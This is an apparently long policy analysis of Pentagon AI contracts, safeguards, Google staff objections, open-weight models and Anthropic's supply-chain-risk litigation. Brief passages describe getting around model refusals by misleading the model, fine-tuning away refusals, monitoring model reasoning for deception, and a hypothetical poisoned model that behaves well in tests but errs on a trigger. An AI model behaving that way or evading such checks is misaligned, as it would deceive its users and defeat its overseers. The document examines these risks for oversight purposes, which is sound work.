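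### A million requests a day

A rough calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much work the safety stack could create for OpenAI's cleared staff. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden, and a classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
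| Permitted requests | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All requests | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are real, so reviewers would read roughly 11 false alarms for each forbidden request they found. At ten minutes per flag, the reviews would take about 182 hours a day, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends as well would require a total staff of about 32. If reviewers had to ask the military unit what a request was for, and this raised the average to half an hour, the work would take 68 people a day. All of them would need clearances, and some would need access to specially restricted programs.

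OpenAI could avoid the delay by automatically blocking every flagged request, but then about 1,000 legitimate requests a day would fail. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would have a legitimate one blocked about once every 50 days, which is a minor nuisance when drafting a memo but could be dangerous in combat.

Fewer false alarms would help a great deal. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.01% of permitted requests, nearly half of its flags would be correct. But making a classifier less sensitive usually makes it miss more forbidden requests.

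A 90% catch rate is probably too optimistic for surveillance. Anthropic reports that its first "constitutional classifiers" blocked 95% of attempts to get around Claude's safety training. But one of its examples of a forbidden request is help with making a chemical weapon, where the purpose is often clear from the text. Surveillance is harder to recognize. In the earlier example of the 50,000 city residents, a single prompt could look so much like a request about a suspected foreign agent that even a perfect reader couldn't tell them apart.

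Mass surveillance takes a lot of requests, which gives OpenAI one advantage in detecting it. If the classifier caught only 1% of 50,000 similar prompts, 500 flags would come from the same project, and a reviewer would probably notice. But software would write those prompts from a template, so a classifier that missed the first one might well miss nearly all of them.

A better method would be to look for unusual numbers of similar requests over days or weeks, as Anthropic does on its commercial service. This could work even if no single prompt looked suspicious. But it requires someone to store the requests and let OpenAI search them, which is why the unpublished terms on logs matter.

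### Engineers and researchers with clearances

OpenAI promises to send cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". An engineer who helps build an application can learn what it is for. If an analyst asked for help connecting the model to a database of Americans' locations, the engineer could object before anyone sent a prompt.

"In the loop" could mean that researchers approve each new application, or that they get an occasional briefing. OpenAI has not published how many people it will send, whether they can halt a project, or what they may report to headquarters. The staff would be helping a department with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, so they could not follow every project.

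In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. An OpenAI document dated February 27 allows the company's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, to help government employees install and use the system. That would bring the engineers close to the most sensitive uses, but an engineer whose job is to make the product useful to a commander may find it awkward to police how that commander uses it.

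The document also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The section may give OpenAI the powers the company describes, or it may concern the Pentagon's own oversight of the system. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements covering classified networks, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI got better terms.

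### How the contract words the red lines

The published clauses are narrower than the red lines OpenAI announced.

| Announced red line | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. The March amendment adds a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" |
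| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over such decisions where the same authorities require a human to approve them |

The weapons clause applies only if some other rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may not be the same as human control, and it allows such weapons if they pass its reviews. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the clause doesn't cover an approved autonomous weapon. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for realistic testing, which might keep an unreliable weapon out of use but wouldn't stop one that passed the tests.

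The clause on automated decisions has the same weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* imagines an AI that searches a huge database of messages and gives every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, and considers this currently lawful. That sounds much like the social credit system OpenAI gave as an example of a red line. But if no law requires a human to approve the scores, the clause on automated decisions wouldn't forbid them, though the surveillance clauses might.

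OpenAI was also asked what would happen if the government changed the rules. It answered that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the current standards would continue to apply. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives the weapons directive's date, January 25, 2023, only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

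The contract cites surveillance laws by names that include a year, such as the "FISA Act of 1978", so the citations presumably cover later amendments too. According to thezvi, almost all the available legal opinions rejected OpenAI's claim that the contract preserves the current rules, although there was a case for that claim about the weapons directive. An unpublished clause could still prove OpenAI right. Even then, the contract would also preserve today's gaps, such as the government's practice of buying location data without a warrant.

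### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

The original surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of "private" information. An agency could point to almost any internal rule as a constraint. It could also argue that data for sale to anyone isn't private. The March amendment deals with the second problem by expressly covering "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

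The new language is an improvement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote that it goes beyond current law if the Pentagon carries it out in good faith. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he had no obvious reason to favor OpenAI. An analyst who set out to profile 50,000 Americans using purchased location records would appear to break the contract, even if the agency's lawyers considered the project legal.

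However, the amendment bans only "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, and "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring. Suppose the analyst instead asked for everyone in the city who had been in contact with a certain foreign company. The stated target would be the company, and information about Americans would be a by-product. The government calls this "incidental" collection, and EFF notes that the government has defended mass surveillance programs this way for years.

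*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the wording was a "get out of jail free card".

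Tillipman suggests two ways to close this gap, neither of which is in the published text. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or it could require special procedures whenever such results appear.

The word "surveillance" can also be read narrowly. Laperruque explains that the government has long applied it only to collecting information, not to searching what it already has. Carson, playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer in comments that thezvi reproduces, argued that analyzing purchased data would therefore not count as surveillance. He added that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply watching someone over time. On that reading, an analyst could ask who had a Samsung phone near a particular street in Tulsa on March 2, because that is a single question about the past.

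The argument is not fully convincing, because the amendment mentions the "use" of commercial data, and that word would have little purpose if the limit never covered analyzing such data. But the sentence describes what "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit, and the clause before it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman thinks this structure leaves the Pentagon to interpret the rules. It may also explain why the department accepted these clauses from OpenAI after refusing Anthropic's clause on bulk data.

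OpenAI and the Pentagon may not agree about what is legal now. When asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon acquire or analyze commercial data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* disputed this, citing the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of location data. If OpenAI relied on this mistaken view when it agreed to "all lawful purposes", it gave the Pentagon more freedom than it realized.

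### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

With the amendment, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services. This could matter more than the surveillance clauses, because those agencies hold much of the data that people worry about. OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" the exclusion, but the exclusion wasn't in the contract language it quoted. Altman said serving those agencies would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

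Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, partly because it would keep OpenAI's tools away from urgent analysis for the war on Iran. Rozenshtein, who like Carson had not seen the contract, thought a real exclusion would appear there and not merely in a tweet.

A binding exclusion could still allow a lot of intelligence work. Combatant commands have their own intelligence staff, and the contract has a clause about "intelligence activities" that would be largely unnecessary if OpenAI had excluded all such work. Laperruque asks whether an excluded agency could get another Pentagon office to run a task for it, or use the model through a joint task force. OpenAI might catch this if its logs showed where the data came from, but the request would come from a permitted user's account.

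The exclusion may also be temporary. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", but did not say what those safeguards would be.

### The right to terminate

OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, "as with any contract". But termination rights in federal contracting depend on the type of agreement, and Tillipman notes that OpenAI didn't identify which type it had signed. Documents The Intercept obtained suggest that the agreement expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. If so, it is probably an "other transaction", a type of agreement that falls outside the usual federal procurement rules. OpenAI would then have only the termination rights it negotiated, and it hasn't published them.

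Termination is also a drastic remedy. It would withdraw the model from every user because one office had violated the agreement, and it would come only after the violation. If finding a violation depended on the meaning of a disputed word such as "deliberate", OpenAI would risk losing in court and owing damages.

The Pentagon might also refuse to give up the model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. OpenAI might be able to shut down its model itself if its staff control the servers, but it hasn't said publicly whether they do.

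According to thezvi in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, Altman has said he is ready to pull the plug if the Pentagon goes too far. He has said that it isn't OpenAI's job to interpret the law, but that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional uses even if the Pentagon considered them legal. Refusing them would seem to require OpenAI to interpret the Constitution.

### Amodei's charge of "safety theater"

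Dario Amodei attacked the deal in a 1,600-word memo to employees that soon leaked. He called safeguards like OpenAI's "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. He argued that a model can't know where its data come from or whether a human is involved, and that getting around a refusal is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". He also wrote that Palantir had offered both companies a classifier, which he believed was really meant to placate unhappy employees.

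According to Fortune, Amodei also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". The memo drew criticism even from people who had broadly supported Anthropic in the dispute, and Amodei apologized for it. His technical argument is mostly right, as the example of the city residents shows, though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, and the 20% figure is a rough impression.

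The same argument counts against Claude Gov, which can't determine where its data come from either. OpenAI similarly said that other developers had reduced their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. This fairly describes Claude Gov, given what Anthropic later told the courts. Thezvi disagrees, writing that Claude Gov had classifiers that could block requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries, but those claims are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April filing.

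OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This may be true of the technical safeguards, if they work as OpenAI describes. The claim is much harder to defend for the contract language, because Anthropic's two bans applied even to lawful uses, while two of OpenAI's three limits depend entirely on what other rules already require.

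### Evidence since the spring

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate document on February 6, three weeks before the agreement on classified networks. It indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number.

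OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. But the Freedom of Information Act request asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

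The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording, which suggests that it wanted fewer refusals. A model can have safety training and still refuse very little. When it refuses less, OpenAI has to depend more on its classifiers and staff.

There is little evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards or its cleared staff work. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines and that the signed agreement includes these restrictions, but gave no figures for refusals, flags or reviews. According to The Intercept, it is unclear what oversight, if any, AI companies have once the Pentagon is using their software.

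OpenAI announced on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that it was bringing a custom ChatGPT to the Pentagon's general AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon did not add it until August 31, after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Use of a model on a classified network may likewise begin long after it is announced.

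In October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar indicated that the Pentagon was using OpenAI's models in Palantir's software. If so, it is unclear how the Pentagon gets them. In March, a person familiar with OpenAI's plans had told reporters that the company was not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects. That may have changed, or Palantir may be getting the models through Microsoft's classified clouds, where it was an early customer. If the models come through Microsoft, OpenAI's classifiers and cleared engineers might not be involved.

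## Google, xAI and open-weight models: agreements with other suppliers

OpenAI said when it announced its February agreement that it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Google signed an agreement for classified work two months later, on terms that appear weaker than OpenAI's. xAI had already signed by then, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight suppliers without publishing the contracts. An agency can also run some models without an agreement, because their developers have published the weights for anyone to download.

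### The eight suppliers

The War Department announced that the eight companies would deploy their technology "for lawful operational use". This phrase doesn't rule out further limits in a particular contract. OpenAI, one of the eight, has a contract with written limits on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael describing the agreements more broadly, as support for the armed services "for all lawful use cases".

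xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, so the announcement lists SpaceX. It agreed in February to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems and accepted the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI also seems more willing than its rivals to work on weapons. In February, Axios described it as the only leading AI developer bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, apart from a limited OpenAI bid to translate voice commands. By September the military was using Grok in Palantir's Maven system, where Michael said users found it "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude, as Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported.

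*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted terms similar to the terms OpenAI and xAI accepted. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) lists Nvidia as a model supplier, and Amazon and Microsoft as infrastructure suppliers. A cloud company that accepts "any lawful use" for its servers may not be able to accept it for another developer's model running on them.

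Microsoft's position is particularly unclear. The company says its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, bind all customers. If the May agreement overrides those terms, Microsoft has given the Pentagon permission that it refused to the Israeli military. If the terms still apply, the Pentagon has accepted the kind of supplier limit it rejected from Anthropic.

Less is known about Reflection, which the German broadcaster DW describes as a start-up making open-source AI. As of July, it had not publicly released a model. Oracle, the eighth company, joined the list a few hours after the others. In its press release, Oracle (2026) described its agreement as covering "lawful use".

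| Supplier | What it mainly supplies | "Any lawful use" | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Must adjust safety settings on request | Can see use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini models | Accepted, by press reports | Uses that "should not" happen | Yes, by press reports | Probably not |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok models | Accepted, by a defense official's account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
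| Microsoft | Cloud servers, including for OpenAI's models | Accepted, by press reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Cloud servers | Accepted, by press reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Chips and open-weight models | Accepted, by press reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | Accepted, by Michael's account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
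| Oracle | Cloud servers | "Lawful use", by its own account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" in the table means that the answer depends on unpublished contract terms. In a July 6 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, despite earlier requests. Warren asked for the full text of all eight contracts, whether they were identical, and whether they allowed "incidental" surveillance. She also asked whether any of the companies had received narrower language that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. The answer would help show whether the department objected to the limits Anthropic wanted or to the company itself.

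### Google's "should not"

Google's terms are the best known of the seven because The Information, a technology news site, reported some of the wording, which lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites its own source for the "all lawful use" standard. Google confirmed to Bloomberg that it had amended its Pentagon contract.

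The contract does mention both of Anthropic's red lines. In the passage Turner reproduces, the parties agree that the system isn't meant for, and "should not" be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers who want to create a duty normally write "shall not", and experts told Nolan that the wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to respect the limits. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He added that OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so another clause could undercut the guarantee.

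Another weakness of the sentence is that the words about human oversight might apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. On that reading, the parties have no objection to mass surveillance of Americans as long as a person supervises it properly. In the earlier example of the 50,000 city residents, an analyst who reviewed the model's scores before passing them on might be enough supervision. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity. A spokesperson told Axios that Google opposes both uses, but put "without appropriate human oversight" at the end, where it could apply to either or both.

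The reported text also doesn't define "appropriate." Axios notes that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because a person with less time than that may just approve whatever appears on the screen. The reported wording doesn't guarantee even five seconds, which is very little time to decide whether a building is a school.

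According to the same reports, the contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. This clause alone would not have been a large concession, since Anthropic said it never wanted such a right. But combined with the "should not" wording, it leaves Google with almost nothing to enforce. If Google somehow learned of the 50,000 profiles, it could point out that both sides had agreed the system was not meant for this. That might embarrass the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could reply that its lawyers had approved the project.

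The sentence may have slightly more effect inside the government. An uneasy analyst could cite it to a superior, as with Anthropic's proposed limits. But the superior could fairly answer that the sentence describes an intention and that the contract elsewhere allows any lawful purpose.

### Adjusting the safety settings

Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock reads this clause as requiring Google to remove a technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. The reported wording, "help in adjusting", might require less than that, but outsiders can't check without the contract. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards.

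Some adjustment of filters and refusals is routine. Commercial customers can loosen certain Gemini filters themselves, and Anthropic made Claude Gov less likely to refuse military requests. A filter that blocks descriptions of injuries, for example, would hinder an army medic. But Anthropic decided which refusals to relax, and could have kept one that protected a red line. Under Bullock's reading, Google would have to relax even a filter that protected a red line if asked, unless the use was illegal.

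It is also unclear whether "settings and filters" covers refusals that Gemini learned in training, which Google could change only by supplying a new version of the model. If it does not, those refusals might remain as a safeguard, though the Pentagon could still ask Google to change them.

Google would learn something from each request, because it can hardly fix a filter without knowing what the filter blocked. For example, a request to let the model rank named individuals by their political views would be revealing. But the government could describe the problem more vaguely, and the Google staff who handled the request might need clearances and be unable to discuss it. Still, these requests may be one of the few ways Google learns about classified use.

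### What Google can see through an API

Google told Bloomberg that the agreement included API access (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). An API lets one program send requests to another. On Google's commercial service, those requests go to Google's computers, where the company can scan them, so "API access" sounds as if Google keeps some oversight.

Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, thinks this impression is wrong because a commander would not send mission details to an ordinary Google data center. Turner guesses that Google instead supplies servers that run Gemini inside the military's closed network, with no connection to Google. The military's software would still send requests through an API, but the requests would stay inside the building.

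This guess is plausible. Google sells a disconnected version of its cloud that can run Gemini, and the Pentagon's rules require a closed environment for Secret work. Management told staff that API access to commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", was a responsible approach. That statement doesn't contradict Turner, because a Google server can sit on a military base. Google employees with security clearances could also be operating the servers. The Google papers that The Intercept had obtained by September don't include the agreement on classified networks, so they don't settle the question.

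Turner also worries about who would monitor the model's own behavior. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs that a model is deceiving its users or pursuing a goal of its own. On a closed network, that work would fall to military staff, who may not have the training for it. A usage policy can't replace this monitoring, because a model could misbehave even when its users have done nothing wrong.

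The companies do hear about the Pentagon's plans in other ways. The Intercept's documents show that Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed to exchange information with the department under their 2025 prototype contracts. The Pentagon may brief them on operational missions and threats, and the companies take part in simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their models. Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI". A developer could learn from these exchanges that the Pentagon wants to use AI for intelligence analysis, and might influence how it does so. But the Pentagon chooses what to include in a briefing about intended uses, and the briefing would not reveal what an analyst typed into the model.

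### Objections from Google's staff

On April 27, more than 580 Google employees sent a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to refuse all classified work. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day. The letter's signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, along with senior DeepMind researchers, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, one DeepMind researcher told Nolan.

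Their central argument was that if Google accepted classified work, harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They concluded that refusing all such work was the only way to guarantee that Google was not involved. Quartz (2026) reports that they also wanted Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

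The first half of this argument is sound for an air-gapped copy of a model. The conclusion is broader than necessary, since refusing everything also rules out translating captured documents or planning supply routes. Google could have asked for classifiers and staff with security clearances inside the network, as OpenAI did, but the signatories wanted a guarantee, which those measures can't provide.

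Turner had tried a narrower approach, drafting 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules in March. The terms would have required a person to control each use of force, with exceptions for purposes such as missile defense. They would also have barred the use of Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation, which would have clearly excluded the 50,000 profiles. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance with the rule on weapons. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memoranda explaining why a planned use was lawful.

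These terms addressed who can check, which the published parts of the OpenAI agreement mostly leave to OpenAI. They would probably have failed in negotiation. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused them, but argues that Google could then have refused to sign. The terms never reached negotiation. Turner sent the draft to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who referred it to policy staff, and by Turner's account nobody evaluated it before Google signed.

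Google's management defended the deal. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, replied to the staff the day after the signing, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). Nolan reports that Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan complained that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement. None of the reported replies addressed the staff's point that Google couldn't see how the Pentagon used Gemini.

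Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, both resigned over the agreement. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass". In June, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported Mayrhofer's resignation. In October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to.

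Google's internal ethics review can stop a project. In February, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after such a review, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg. Google officially blamed a lack of resources. The reviewers could judge that project because the contest specified what the software was for. Turner points out that they can't weigh the benefits and harms of a general model in the same way if the customer may use it for any lawful purpose and doesn't report how it is used.

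### Weights that anyone can download

With an open-weight model, the developer may not know that the customer exists. In August 2025 OpenAI published two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one can run on a single data-center chip and the smaller one on a good laptop.

OpenAI released the two models under the Apache 2.0 license, a standard free-software license that lets anyone use, copy, change and sell them. Its main conditions apply to people who pass copies on, who must include the license and mark the files they changed. An agency that keeps its copy to itself has almost no obligations. OpenAI added a very short usage policy that asks users to comply with applicable law. So OpenAI had in effect granted everyone "any lawful use" of these models a month before the Pentagon asked Anthropic for new terms.

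To use gpt-oss on a classified network, an agency could download the files on an ordinary computer, scan them for malicious code and transfer them on an approved disk. Free software can run the model without an OpenAI account or any contact with the company. OpenAI might see that its files had been downloaded many thousands of times, but it couldn't tell which copies were on a government server.

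The agency can then train the model further on its own material. In October 2025 the American company EdgeRunner AI described a version of the smaller gpt-oss model that it had trained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. In the company's own tests, this version matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on most of the military tasks. It could also run on a device with no network connection, a kind of deployment that OpenAI excluded from its Pentagon agreement.

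More training can also weaken a model's refusals. A model tends to become more compliant when the new examples reward answers that its original developer trained it to withhold, sometimes even if the person training it has a different aim. This takes far less computing power than training the original model. OpenAI expected some people to try to weaken refusals this way, so before the release it trained versions to help with biological and cyber attacks. It concluded that even these did not reach its threshold for high risk. Those tests covered catastrophic misuse, so they offer little reassurance about surveillance, where individual requests are often easy to fulfill and look harmless.

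An open-weight developer can write stricter terms. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibited military use and espionage, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. That month Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorized. Reuters had learned of the tool from the researchers' published papers, but an intelligence agency would not normally publish such papers.

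Most of the remaining safeguards are the agency's own. Officials still have to approve the system before anyone uses it for real work. The agency can log prompts and run its own classifiers, and its lawyers and inspector general have the same duties as with any other software. An integrator may also refuse to build a particular application. The model's built-in refusals also remain, but no contract with OpenAI prevents anyone from training them away.

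### Whether open weights make negotiated limits pointless

If the government can run a capable model on these terms, it could move any work that Anthropic's two clauses forbid to a model without them. Anthropic's long fight over the clauses might therefore seem futile, but the strength of that argument depends on how difficult the work is.

The argument is strong for surveillance such as profiling the 50,000 residents, which is easy for a language model. If each person's records contain 3,000 words, a server that processes 5,000 words a second could get through all 150 million words overnight, in a little over eight hours. Summarizing the records and scoring each person from 1 to 10 doesn't require the best model available.

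Open-weight models are weaker for difficult work, such as planning a cyber operation or carrying out a long investigation with little supervision. The best ones are some months behind the best closed models. Many of the strongest also come from Chinese companies, which an American intelligence agency would have reason to avoid. The Pentagon evidently cares about a gap of this size. In September Michael told reporters that relying on a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier" would put troops in a worse position. Gpt-oss had been available for six months when Hegseth threatened Anthropic. If it had been good enough for everything the Pentagon wanted, the Pentagon could have used it and let Anthropic keep its two clauses.

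But open-weight models keep improving. If they are six months behind closed models, a closed developer that refuses delays access to a given capability by about six months. The delay may still be worthwhile if Congress uses the time, although so far it has not.

An agency also needs people to connect a model to its data, fix failures and train users, and downloading the model doesn't provide them. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a personal Claude subscription at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of agents and connections to other software, not the quality of the model. Companies other than the developer can also provide this support, as Palantir already does for several developers' models, including Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron. The War Department expects all eight suppliers to provide resources for deployment, which may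 be why it wanted agreements with companies whose models it could download anyway.

An agency can also avoid Anthropic's terms without using an open-weight model. It can turn to Grok, a closed model whose developer has reportedly accepted "all lawful use" and can offer support. Similarly, when Google let its Project Maven contract expire after staff protests in 2018, Palantir took over the work. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever Google did, but thinks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have held out together if Google had shown more independence early on. Such a coalition could have kept similar limits on most of the best closed models, but not on the copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

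A developer's limit can still matter when the customer has alternatives. It keeps the developer's model, and the employees who build it, out of work those employees object to, which was much of what Google's staff wanted. It also means that someone in the agency has to decide to move a project to another model, and may have to explain why. If the reason is that one supplier forbids mass surveillance, a lawyer or an inspector general may want to know more about the project. This modest protection disappears if the agency starts with an open-weight model, because it then has no supplier's rule to avoid.

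## The court cases: whether a developer without access can be a security risk

While other suppliers signed agreements with the Pentagon, Anthropic was challenging its exclusion in court. Two federal courts have issued conflicting rulings. In August 2026 a judge in California found that Anthropic had no way to interfere with a deployed model and that the government had punished it for speaking out. In September an appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon could exclude Claude anyway, largely because of limits Anthropic trains into the model before delivery.

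### Two laws and two courts

On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code dates from a time when Congress worried that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

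| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
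| Warning to the supplier | The statute doesn't require one in advance | Required in advance, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | A district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear such a challenge |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. In the California case, it also challenged two orders posted on social media on February 27. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth had barred contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Both orders went beyond either law, and the government later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order.

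The courts split from the start, and for months one designation was blocked while the other remained in force. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and both orders. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

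### From live interference to a poisoned model

In his memorandum of March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael had warned mainly that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would do this. A week later he filed another declaration that dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

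By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing about "model poisoning". They told Judge Lin that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

A developer can poison a model without having a back door into it. In theory, Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to behave normally in tests but make subtle errors whenever a prompt mentioned a certain kind of operation, and the Pentagon would then install the flaw itself. Anthropic's evidence about access therefore didn't refute this new theory, as it had the old one.

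But any developer could poison a model, so the theory did not justify singling out Anthropic. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, and Lin reasoned that a danger from future models was not an emergency. The Pentagon was already auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit had found any.

The change of theory also made the contract dispute seem almost irrelevant. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's rights under the contract. A company willing to do that could agree to any clause and do it anyway. Lin took the government's argument as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting "all lawful uses".

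### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on nearly all of its claims. Anthropic had submitted detailed evidence that it couldn't reach a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it.

Judge Lin then considered what "sabotage" means. Michael had argued that Anthropic's contract terms met the legal definition of a supply chain risk because they would give the company an "operational veto". Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Congress had written it with counterfeit parts and hidden defects in mind. A supplier that openly states and argues for its terms is doing nearly the opposite of acting covertly.

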